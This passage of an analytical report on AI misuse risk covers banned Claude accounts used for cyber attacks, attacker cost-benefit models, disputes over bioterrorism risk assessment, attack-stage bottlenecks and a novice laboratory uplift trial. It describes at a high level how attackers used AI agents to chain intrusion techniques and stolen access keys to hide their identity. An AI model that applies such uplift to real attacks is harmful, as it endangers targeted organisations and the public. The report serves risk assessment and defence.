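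GTG-1002 used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of actors that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk. They argue that the group differed from those actors in how it used an agent to link the techniques together. This supports the claim that the group used AI in an unusual way, but it doesn't show how much more damage the group did as a result. They gave the group their maximum risk score of 100, but they explain that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

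### What the companies' newer reports show

Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts this way. Anthropic had banned all of them for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent of the users sought help developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, and their average risk score was about ten points higher than the other users'. The share of users rated medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

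The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages do not describe everyone Anthropic banned, let alone all attackers. They conclude that more actors are using AI, which may well be true, but a rising share of risky users among selected accounts is not enough to show it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The actors were varied:

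- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. Anthropic considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service.
- Criminals linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters stole data from software providers and the providers' customers.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.
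- A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. They show that such actors exist, but not what proportion of attackers are states, criminals or activists.

Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes five scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. One of them spent weeks planning experiments with avian influenza. The same work can serve defence or public health, so an analyst should not simply count the five as would-be attackers.

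### What each company can and cannot see

An AI developer is unusually well placed to see an attack being prepared. With influence operations, Anthropic can watch someone plan a campaign and write the material before anything appears online. Once the material is published, the company depends on outside researchers and other platforms to learn what happened. It may also struggle to identify the user. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

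OpenAI is in a similar position with its own users. Neither company can see what people do with a rival's model. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, notes that open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Actors who move to them after a ban can disappear from these reports, so reported misuse could fall only because they have moved.

Google has an additional source of evidence because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches for the victims. Murray and colleagues describe a study that drew on more than 12,000 real-world incidents involving AI, and SaferAI notes that the data came from Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group. Evidence from victims can include attacks by people who never used a Google model. However, a fraudulent message or a piece of malware often carries no reliable sign that AI helped to make it.

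### Does AI mainly help novices or skilled groups?

Whether AI helps novices or skilled groups more can depend on whether help is measured by the relative increase in their chance of success or by the damage it adds. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of a successful attack from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and a professional group's from 20 to 30 per cent. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the group's only by half. But if a successful attack does $10,000 of damage for the novice and $10 million for the group, AI adds $90 to the expected damage of each novice attempt and $1 million to that of each group attempt. AI would have to assist about 11,000 novice attempts to add as much expected damage as it adds to one attempt by the group.

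In SaferAI's models, AI did not consistently help attackers at the bottom of the scale more than those at the top, or the reverse. However, this result is based on estimates by experts and language models, and SaferAI's researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Anthropic goes further in its latest report, claiming that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop, a security news site, summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The cases partly support this, especially that of the activist who got inside 14 organisations, but the attackers were not clearly novices. One of the two Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The activist built a custom scanning tool and exploited a previously undocumented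 flaw, though how much Claude helped with each is unknown. Anthropic doesn't establish what the student or the activist could have done without Claude.

The evidence that skilled groups benefit most is no stronger. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, of 0.28, between an actor's technical skill and the rest of its risk score, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation between actors. Skilled attackers may also be better at avoiding bans, in which case the sample would contain too few of them. Supporting either claim would require comparing each actor's results with and without AI, which the researchers did not do.

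The claim about novices looks weaker for influence campaigns. The network run by one French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. Material reached the widest real audiences when state media distributed it. AI let small operators publish a lot without giving them an audience. Anthropic stopped several campaigns early, though, and some of those might have found readers had they continued.

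The cyber cases better fit the narrower claim that AI lets a few people with some skill run campaigns that once needed a team. If this claim is right, the number of people, which is one of the measures RAND's scale uses for an attacker's capacity, becomes less reliable. A group of three might belong in OC2 by its size and OC3 by what it can do, so an analyst should record size and capability separately. These cases don't show what a true novice could do with a stronger model. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, the misuse in Anthropic's September report did not involve the company's most capable models.

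## What makes an actor try, or hold back?

Most people who could use a model to attack someone never will, and those who do attack have some choice about when and whom. For a criminal gang, that choice is largely about money. A simple rule is that an actor driven by gain makes an attempt when

pG − c − qS > 0.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from a success, *c* the cost of an attempt, *q* the chance of capture and *S* the penalty, expressed in money. As an illustration, suppose a gang would make $200,000 from a successful extortion and runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a capture that would cost it $500,000.

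| Situation | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | $5,000 | −$1,500 |
| AI improves the attack | 3% | $5,000 | +$500 |
| AI makes the attack cheaper | 2% | $2,000 | +$1,500 |

Without AI, the gang expects to lose money and stays out. It breaks even at a 2.75 per cent chance of success, so a model that raises the chance to 3 per cent leads the gang to try. A model that only cuts the cost has the same effect without changing the chance of success per attempt, so an analyst who looked only at success rates would conclude that AI had made no difference.

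Deterrence works by increasing the last term of the formula. With the chance of success at 3 per cent, doubling the chance of capture to two in a thousand reduces the expected result to zero, and the gang has no reason to attack. Doubling the penalty has the same effect in the formula, though a gang that has never seen anyone arrested may care little about the length of the sentence. The gang's decision depends on what it believes, so it may attack at a loss if it overrates a model's help, and a defence it doesn't know about will not deter it.

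The rule also treats each attack in isolation. A gang with several profitable options will take the best one, so a firm that improves its defences may only send the gang to another firm. That helps the first firm, but total harm might hardly change.

### Where the rule fits badly

The rule fits extortion because both sides of the calculation are roughly in dollars. Someone who kills for an ideology has no *G* in dollars, and may accept prison or death or even see it as part of the reward. A hacker who wants status may gain from publicity that a thief would avoid. States pursue aims over many years and have little fear of arrest. They may fear retaliation, but how much depends on whether the victim can tell who attacked and is willing to respond. Retaliation can also fall on others, such as an attacking group's supporters or the country that shelters it.

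An analyst could include all of this in *G* and *S* by giving martyrdom or prestige a value. The rule would then predict very little, because it would fit any behaviour after the event. A large enough *G* would explain any attack.

These difficulties matter most for weapons meant to kill very large numbers of people. Few groups have tried to use biological weapons, and we can't tell why from the record alone. Perhaps many want to but find it too hard, or hardly any want to because they would lose supporters or face retaliation they could not survive. Suppose one group in a hundred has made an attempt. That is equally consistent with 50 of them wanting such a weapon but 49 finding it too difficult, and with only one wanting it. If AI removed the difficulty altogether, 50 groups would make attempts in the first case and one in the second.

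Specialists disagree about how difficult bioterrorism is. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, called the technical barriers "not insuperable", even for small groups or individuals. If they were right, lack of motive must explain more of why attacks have been rare. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) stressed that an attacker seeking the greatest harm has to get through many complex and often unintuitive steps. If so, AI could increase the number of attempts more by making those steps easier. But DHS was writing about how well terrorists can plan, and its point does not show that difficulty has held most groups back.

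### The dispute over random attackers

Parnell and colleagues criticised a 2006 DHS assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches from a first event to its possible outcomes. The tree ran from a terrorist's decision to attack, through the choice of target and pathogen, to the consequences. Experts gave each branch a probability, including those for the terrorist's choices.

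DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review this work. Its *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found faults ranging from statistical mistakes to the way the assessment represented terrorists. Parnell and his co-authors, who all sat on the review committee, explain that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure. But terrorists can look for the weakest target, and an earthquake can't. The committee wanted DHS to start from what terrorists are trying to achieve and work out what they would do, so that the probability of a choice would be, in the words of a draft that DHS quotes, "an output of analysis, not an input".

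Parnell and colleagues use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate the problem. They argue that Al-Qaeda chose to attack the World Trade Center with aircraft because this would do great damage, so the likelihood and the damage were not independent. They also argue that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda choosing that target and to its choosing that weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This second argument is weaker, because any precisely described attack should have a small probability beforehand, and the tree might still show a large total risk across all targets and weapons.

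Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticized the formula behind several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. One of his objections was that the formula leaves out correlations between these factors.

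For example, a warehouse has a guard on half of all nights, and a thief comes on half of all nights. The thief always succeeds when there is no guard and always fails when there is one. An inspector would put both threat and vulnerability at 0.5 and multiply them to get a 0.25 chance of a theft on any night. But if the thief watches the building and comes only when the guard is away, the chance is 0.5. A second warehouse where both values are a steady 0.6 scores 0.36, so the inspector would rank it as riskier than the first when it is safer. The formula would give the right answer if "vulnerability" meant the chance of success on the nights when the thief comes, but the inspector cannot measure that without knowing how the thief decides when to come.

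### The defence of expert probabilities

The department disputed that its method ignored intelligent adversaries. In a review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) explained that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered terrorists' objectives and decisions. One of the committee's own members had suggested at a 2007 meeting that an analyst's probability could account for the adversary's intelligence. DHS had also run a simpler decision analysis alongside its main analysis, and reported that it confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the rankings. This is mildly reassuring, though two analyses by one department may share the same mistakes.

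Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist, a storm or a machine. They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences, and discussed game theory as a further tool. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS, and the committee's chair, Parnell, had been presenting his own decision model at conferences as the best solution.

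Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker acts on their own knowledge, which may differ from the defender's. In their main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

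If the attacker learns nothing more, he chooses B, and the defender should protect heavily against B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B would work, there is a 40 per cent chance that he discovers it would fail and turns to A, against which the defender has done nothing. The table gives the expected deaths based on Brown and Cox's figures.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Expected deaths, heavy protection against B | Expected deaths, light protection against both |
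|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn before acting. A defender who does not know how much that is can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is light protection against both plans. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation.

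The paper also concludes, without support from its own numbers, that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans, because he sometimes finds that neither would work and gives up. He does attack less often, in 72 per cent of cases instead of every time. But he now attacks only when he will succeed, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent. An AI model that helped people judge their plans could likewise lead to fewer attempts but more harm.

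Another of their examples concerns an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. The gang in the extortion example does this, with a minimum of 2.75 per cent. Past success rates then come only from attacks that somebody thought worth making, so they are little evidence of how the gangs that did not attack would have fared.

Historical records can also mislead when they pool attackers of different skill. Brown and Cox give an invented example in which 46 per cent of type A attacks succeed and only 11 per cent of type B attacks do, so defending against A looks sensible. But elite attackers made nearly all the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks, and each group succeeds about twice as often with B as with A. If the defender protects against A and the attackers switch to B, both groups succeed more often. An analyst can make the same mistake with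 AI-assisted attacks.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Analysts can calculate what an attacker would choose instead of relying on expert probabilities. Cox favours a two-level model in a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. In this model, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker with the least attractive options. Parnell and colleagues report that the research council's committee proposed a three-level version, in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender reacts to the attack with whatever the investment provided. Another proposal was a game-theoretic model, which treats both sides as players whose best moves depend on each other's, with random variation in the consequences.

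DHS reasonably objected that the committee's models assumed terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm. The US government could not always predict this itself, even after years of work. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which nobody has. Terrorists' aims are also hard to reduce to a single quantity to maximise. An analyst who builds a game-theoretic model has to guess at the attacker's goals and beliefs, which may be no easier than guessing the probability of an attack.

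Ezell and colleagues were right that a probability can represent a defender's uncertainty about an intelligent opponent. It can be a reasonable description of today's risk, but it can become wrong if the defender changes something the attacker can observe and keeps using the old probability. Experts could estimate the chance of each attack separately under each possible defence, which would meet much of the criticism. But this would require many more estimates from people with a poor forecasting record. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which expert forecasts of political and military decisions did slightly worse than random guesses.

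### The same gap in a model of AI risk

In SaferAI's method for estimating AI misuse, Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors separately from their chance of success. They ask experts for both at several levels of AI capability, so an expert who thinks a better model will tempt more gangs can give a higher number of actors for that model. But they acknowledge that, to keep the computation manageable, they do not measure how the two vary together, although one would expect more actors to try as the chance of success rises.

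Ignoring the change in how many gangs try can cause a large error. Suppose there are 100 gangs like the one above, except that their costs per attempt are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. At a 2 per cent chance of success, 35 of them expect to profit, and at 3 per cent, 55 do. If each gang that expects to profit tries once, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.7 to 1.65. An analyst who raised the chance of success but kept the number of gangs at 35 would get 1.05, missing nearly two-thirds of the increase.

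An expert who raises the number of gangs to 55 removes most of this error. The rest comes from uncertainty about the chance of success. Suppose the analyst thinks chances of 2 and 3 per cent equally likely. If the number of gangs rises with the chance of success, the average is 1.175 successful attacks. If the two vary independently, it is 1.125. The averages differ little, but treating the two as independent also halves the probability of the worst combination, 55 gangs at 3 per cent, from one in two to one in four. SaferAI's simulation preserves some of the link because it draws all the values in each run from the same expert, and an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

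The gap can also make precautions look less useful than they are. If a safeguard lowers the chance of success from 3 back to 2 per cent, an analyst who still counts 55 gangs will expect 1.1 successful attacks. The true figure would be 0.7, because 20 gangs would give up and leave 35, unless those 20 found another model or an easier victim.

### What developers and defenders stand to gain

The risk depends on the incentives of developers and other firms as well as those of attackers. A developer decides whether to spend another month testing a model, and a firm decides whether to pay for backups. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $50 million and reduce the expected harm to everyone by $200 million. If the developer would bear only $20 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it is $30 million better off releasing the model now. Competition strengthens the incentive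 to release early, because a rival may take the developer's customers during the delay. If the rival releases a similar model anyway, the delay also prevents less harm.

Experts rate competitive pressure among the most serious risks from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities. Assuming no new precautions, they put the chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent. Catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, they put the chance at 10 per cent or less.

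Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures also overlap with those for other risks, because a race causes harm through other events, such as the release of a model that helps criminals. The ratings also do not show how often competition has changed a company's decision. Commercial pressure does not always prevail, since OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment before it had established that Astra was Critical. But the experts judged that users and the public are most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments are mainly responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues regard this mismatch as a source of misaligned incentives.

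Defenders can have a similar problem. Brown and Cox observe that decades of competition to cut costs left American infrastructure lean and fragile. They also criticise the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which protects private owners from losses after a terrorist attack and so gives them less reason to invest in resilience beforehand. They don't measure how much less owners invest, but they warn that the law may leave more attractive targets and make attacks more likely.

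## What resources does an attack need, and which of them does AI supply?

To carry out an attack, an actor needs knowledge, hands-on skill, labour time, money, equipment and materials, and access to the target. Current AI models supply some of these cheaply and hardly affect others.

| Resource | Examples | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How a company network works, which method suits a task | Replaces much of it, if the user can recognise wrong answers |
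| Hands-on skill | Writing working code, handling laboratory samples | Replaces much of it on a computer, but little at a laboratory bench unless the actor also has robots |
| Labour time | Days spent searching, writing and testing | Replaces much of the computer work, but does not speed up most physical processes |
| Money | Wages, rented servers, supplies | Makes an attack cheaper by saving labour, though the model costs money to run |
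| Equipment and materials | Computers, laboratory supplies | Leaves the need unchanged, though it may help the actor choose what to buy |
| Access to the target | A password, entry to a building, an audience | Can help win access through deception or software flaws, but helps little with physical entry |

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from a model than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

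Access is often harder to supply than knowledge, as the influence campaigns with many articles and few readers showed.

### Bottlenecks

Extra help makes little difference if it supplies something the actor already has enough of. Suppose a gang has enough staff to write messages for 1,000 extortion attempts a year, carry out 200 break-ins and negotiate 50 ransoms. If each extortion needs all three, the gang can complete

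min(1,000, 200, 50) = 50.

The total stays at 50 if a model doubles the number of messages or break-ins, but rises to 200 if a model takes over the negotiations, at which point break-ins become the new bottleneck.

Real gangs can move people between tasks. If a model writes the messages, the people who used to write them can learn to negotiate, and the gang can complete more extortions even though it never lacked messages. Money is easier to redirect than labor because it buys most of the other resources. But spare time alone doesn't give an actor a laboratory or a password. An analyst therefore has to consider what an actor could do with the time or money the model saves.

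How much AI helps an attack depends on the actor. According to Chan and colleagues, people working alone gain information and troubleshooting help, but their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can use the same information. Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report uplift, the change AI makes to what an actor can achieve, separately for each type of actor.

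### Pricing each stage of a cyber attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks by asking what resources each stage of an attack requires. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a steep drop in the resources needed for work that used to take experts months. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of household goods.

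Their method has four steps. They first chose the basket of seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. To choose them, they used the collection of more than 12,000 AI-related cyber incidents mentioned earlier and other data on attacks.

Next they looked for the expensive stages. Ten security experts at Google considered how to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. For each stage, they estimated the days of work a typical Google specialist would need and any direct expenses. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost. The cost figures therefore come from ten people's judgements about 13 attacks. The researchers used the 12,000 records mainly to help decide which types of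 attack to study.

The third step is to design tests of the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The fourth is to run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much a model reduces the cost of attacks.

On average, preparing the tools for an attack took about 36 per cent of the resources, reconnaissance took 19 per cent, and installing the tools on the victim's system took 3 per cent. If a stage takes a share *s* of the total and AI cuts the resources it needs by a fraction *r*, the total falls by *s* × *r*. Halving the resources needed for preparation would save 18 per cent of the total, whereas eliminating those needed for installation would save 3 per cent. If preparation needed no resources, reconnaissance would take about 30 per cent of the remaining total.

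These averages can hide large differences between attacks. The final stage, in which attackers carry out what they came to do, cost $525,000 on average, or $16,500 excluding SolarWinds.

Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40 per cent on tasks such as avoiding detection, 30 per cent on developing malware, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting flaws. Murray and colleagues describe the study as measuring how much AI reduces the cost of the bottlenecks in an attack. The study's method calls for that measurement, but the published test measured how often the model solved the challenges.

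The time a model saves depends on how long its attempts take to check, as well as how often they succeed. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, and checking the model's attempt takes two. If the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the expert does the task from scratch whenever it fails, the expected time is 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 hours, a saving of only 10 per cent. With an 11 per cent success rate, the expected time is almost 11 hours, which is longer than the expert would take without the model.

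The researchers judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. That judgement is now out of date, because several later models have completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on their own.

### Cost or probability of success

SaferAI also models a basket of attacks, but its researchers put more weight on the probability that each stage succeeds. Murray and colleagues reason that probabilities can reveal bottlenecks too, and that probability "might be the more universal" measure across different kinds of risk.

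There are further reasons to measure AI's help by the change in an attack's probability of success rather than in its cost. A risk model needs that probability anyway, whereas someone would still have to work out how much harm a fall in cost implies. Cost also works best for actors who can already complete every stage of an attack. For a Google security expert, we can measure each stage in days and dollars. A novice may be unable to complete a stage with the money and time available, which is hard to express as a cost.

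The two measures can also pick out different stages, so an analysis based only on cost can miss a stage where improvement would greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose an attack has one stage that takes 90 per cent of the cost and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and a cheap stage that succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time. Making the expensive stage completely reliable raises this to 10 per cent, while doubling the success rate of the cheap stage raises it to 19 per cent.

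Fraudulent messages fit this description because they cost little and mostly fail. In the Google estimates, delivering the attack to the victim took about 8 per cent of the resources on average, below the threshold for a bottleneck. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gaining initial access is one of the three stages where AI helps most, along with running malicious code and causing the final damage. The comparison is rough because the two teams divide attacks into different stages and SaferAI's results varied a lot within each stage.

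Lower costs can still lead more gangs to attempt attacks, as in the earlier extortion example. SaferAI's experts do not estimate the cost of each stage, so an analyst who wanted to know why attempts were rising would need figures like Google's.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test much of a cyber attack on a computer, but the biological scenario also depends on people's practical laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. One of the people behind the trial explains in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that nobody knew whether the models' high scores on written questions meant that a novice could use one to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

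The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nearly all had little experience of biology. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus, and could try each task as often as they liked. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

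The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant difference.

Other results were more favourable to AI. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, where 55 per cent did. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made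 success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with AI either modestly reducing the chance of success or substantially increasing it.

Too few people finished for the null result to show that AI made no difference. If three more people in the AI group had completed the sequence, the ratio would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.79. The researchers calculate that if AI doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. If AI tripled the odds, the trial would detect it 73 per cent of the time.

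The trial does count against the more dramatic predictions, because it would have shown if mid-2025 models had turned most novices into competent laboratory workers. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with AI. Both the internet group and the AI group did worse than expected, and the AI group fell further short.

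The result is harder to apply to a real attacker. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, which made their work easier. But they could study only during sessions and could not get help from other people, whereas a determined attacker might have more time or a partner with some training. Five people also completed the core sequence without AI, so an analyst should not set the baseline, the risk without AI, at zero for novices who have a stocked laboratory.

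### Why AI does better on written tasks

Studies of written and computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this result is stronger evidence of the models' abilities than of the novices' understanding. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

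The type of task probably explains much of the gap between the two trials, since a correct answer is enough on a written task but still has to be carried out in a laboratory. Newer technology does not explain the gap, because both trials used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The two ratios also measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies.

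Multiplying the ratios would be a worse mistake. The laboratory participants also had to work out what to do, so the 1.42 already includes whatever knowledge they got from the models. An analyst who took 4.16 as AI's effect on knowledge and 1.42 as its effect on hands-on skill would wrongly conclude that AI makes a novice about six times as likely to succeed.

Earlier tests of attack planning found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. The tasks differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, so better models may not explain all of the rise. Still, a null result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

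Murray and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why SaferAI relies on benchmarks. Trials with people are more informative, but they are expensive and their results go out of date quickly, while benchmarks are cheap to repeat for each new model. The laboratory trial shows a limitation of benchmarks, since the models' high scores on written biology tests did not lead to a similar gain in laboratory work.

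### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample clean or tell when cells look unhealthy. Some specialists regard it as the main obstacle that remains when a model can answer every written question. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale stresses that moving from theory to practice is difficult. The article describes working out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it as a skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. Participants in the laboratory trial also seem to have felt that text was not enough, since both groups named YouTube, where they could watch people work, as their most helpful resource.

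Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

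Part of their evidence is that so many people have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that people can learn the skills, but most of those people had teachers, and none of them had to hide what they were doing. The laboratory trial offers better support. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected the task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Very few people completed the whole sequence, though, so success in one basic skill does not mean that someone can combine several.

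It is also unclear how many of the failures in the trial were due to a lack of skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one task using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method before doing any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right components and a method that could work.

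On these figures, the success rate at the bench was 12 in 29 (41 per cent), rather than 12 in 56 (21 per cent). The higher rate may overstate how well the others would have done with correct advice, because people who plan well may also work more carefully. But it suggests that some of the apparent lack of skill was a lack of correct advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

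This matters for predictions because developers can correct a model's advice faster than a novice can gain years of practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect future trials to find larger effects. They may well be right, but no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the size of the change is unknown. SecureBio also has a position in this dispute, as its staff wrote the essay on tacit knowledge and co-wrote both the reanalysis and the study of written tasks.

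Both sides agree that some laboratory judgement takes years to learn, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need it and whether a model could supply enough of it when an experiment goes wrong. The trial cannot settle this because it tested separate tasks, not the whole process of developing a weapon.

### Robots in place of hands

A model can also make up for a lack of manual skill by controlling a machine. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills for AI agents, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to complete a standard procedure.

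A larger project shows how much else such a system needs. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. The project reduced the cost of producing a harmless protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People chose the problem and set the limits of the experiments. The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools, but the team improved some of the biological ingredients at the same time, so the model's share of the gain is unclear. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports that the project's paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

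An attacker who used this approach would need less manual skill but would have to buy a robot or get access to someone else's, so the main constraints would become equipment, money and access. Judgement could also remain scarce, since *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found that the best current models met only about 41 per cent of the criteria for choosing the next experiment.

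## What if no person intends the harm?

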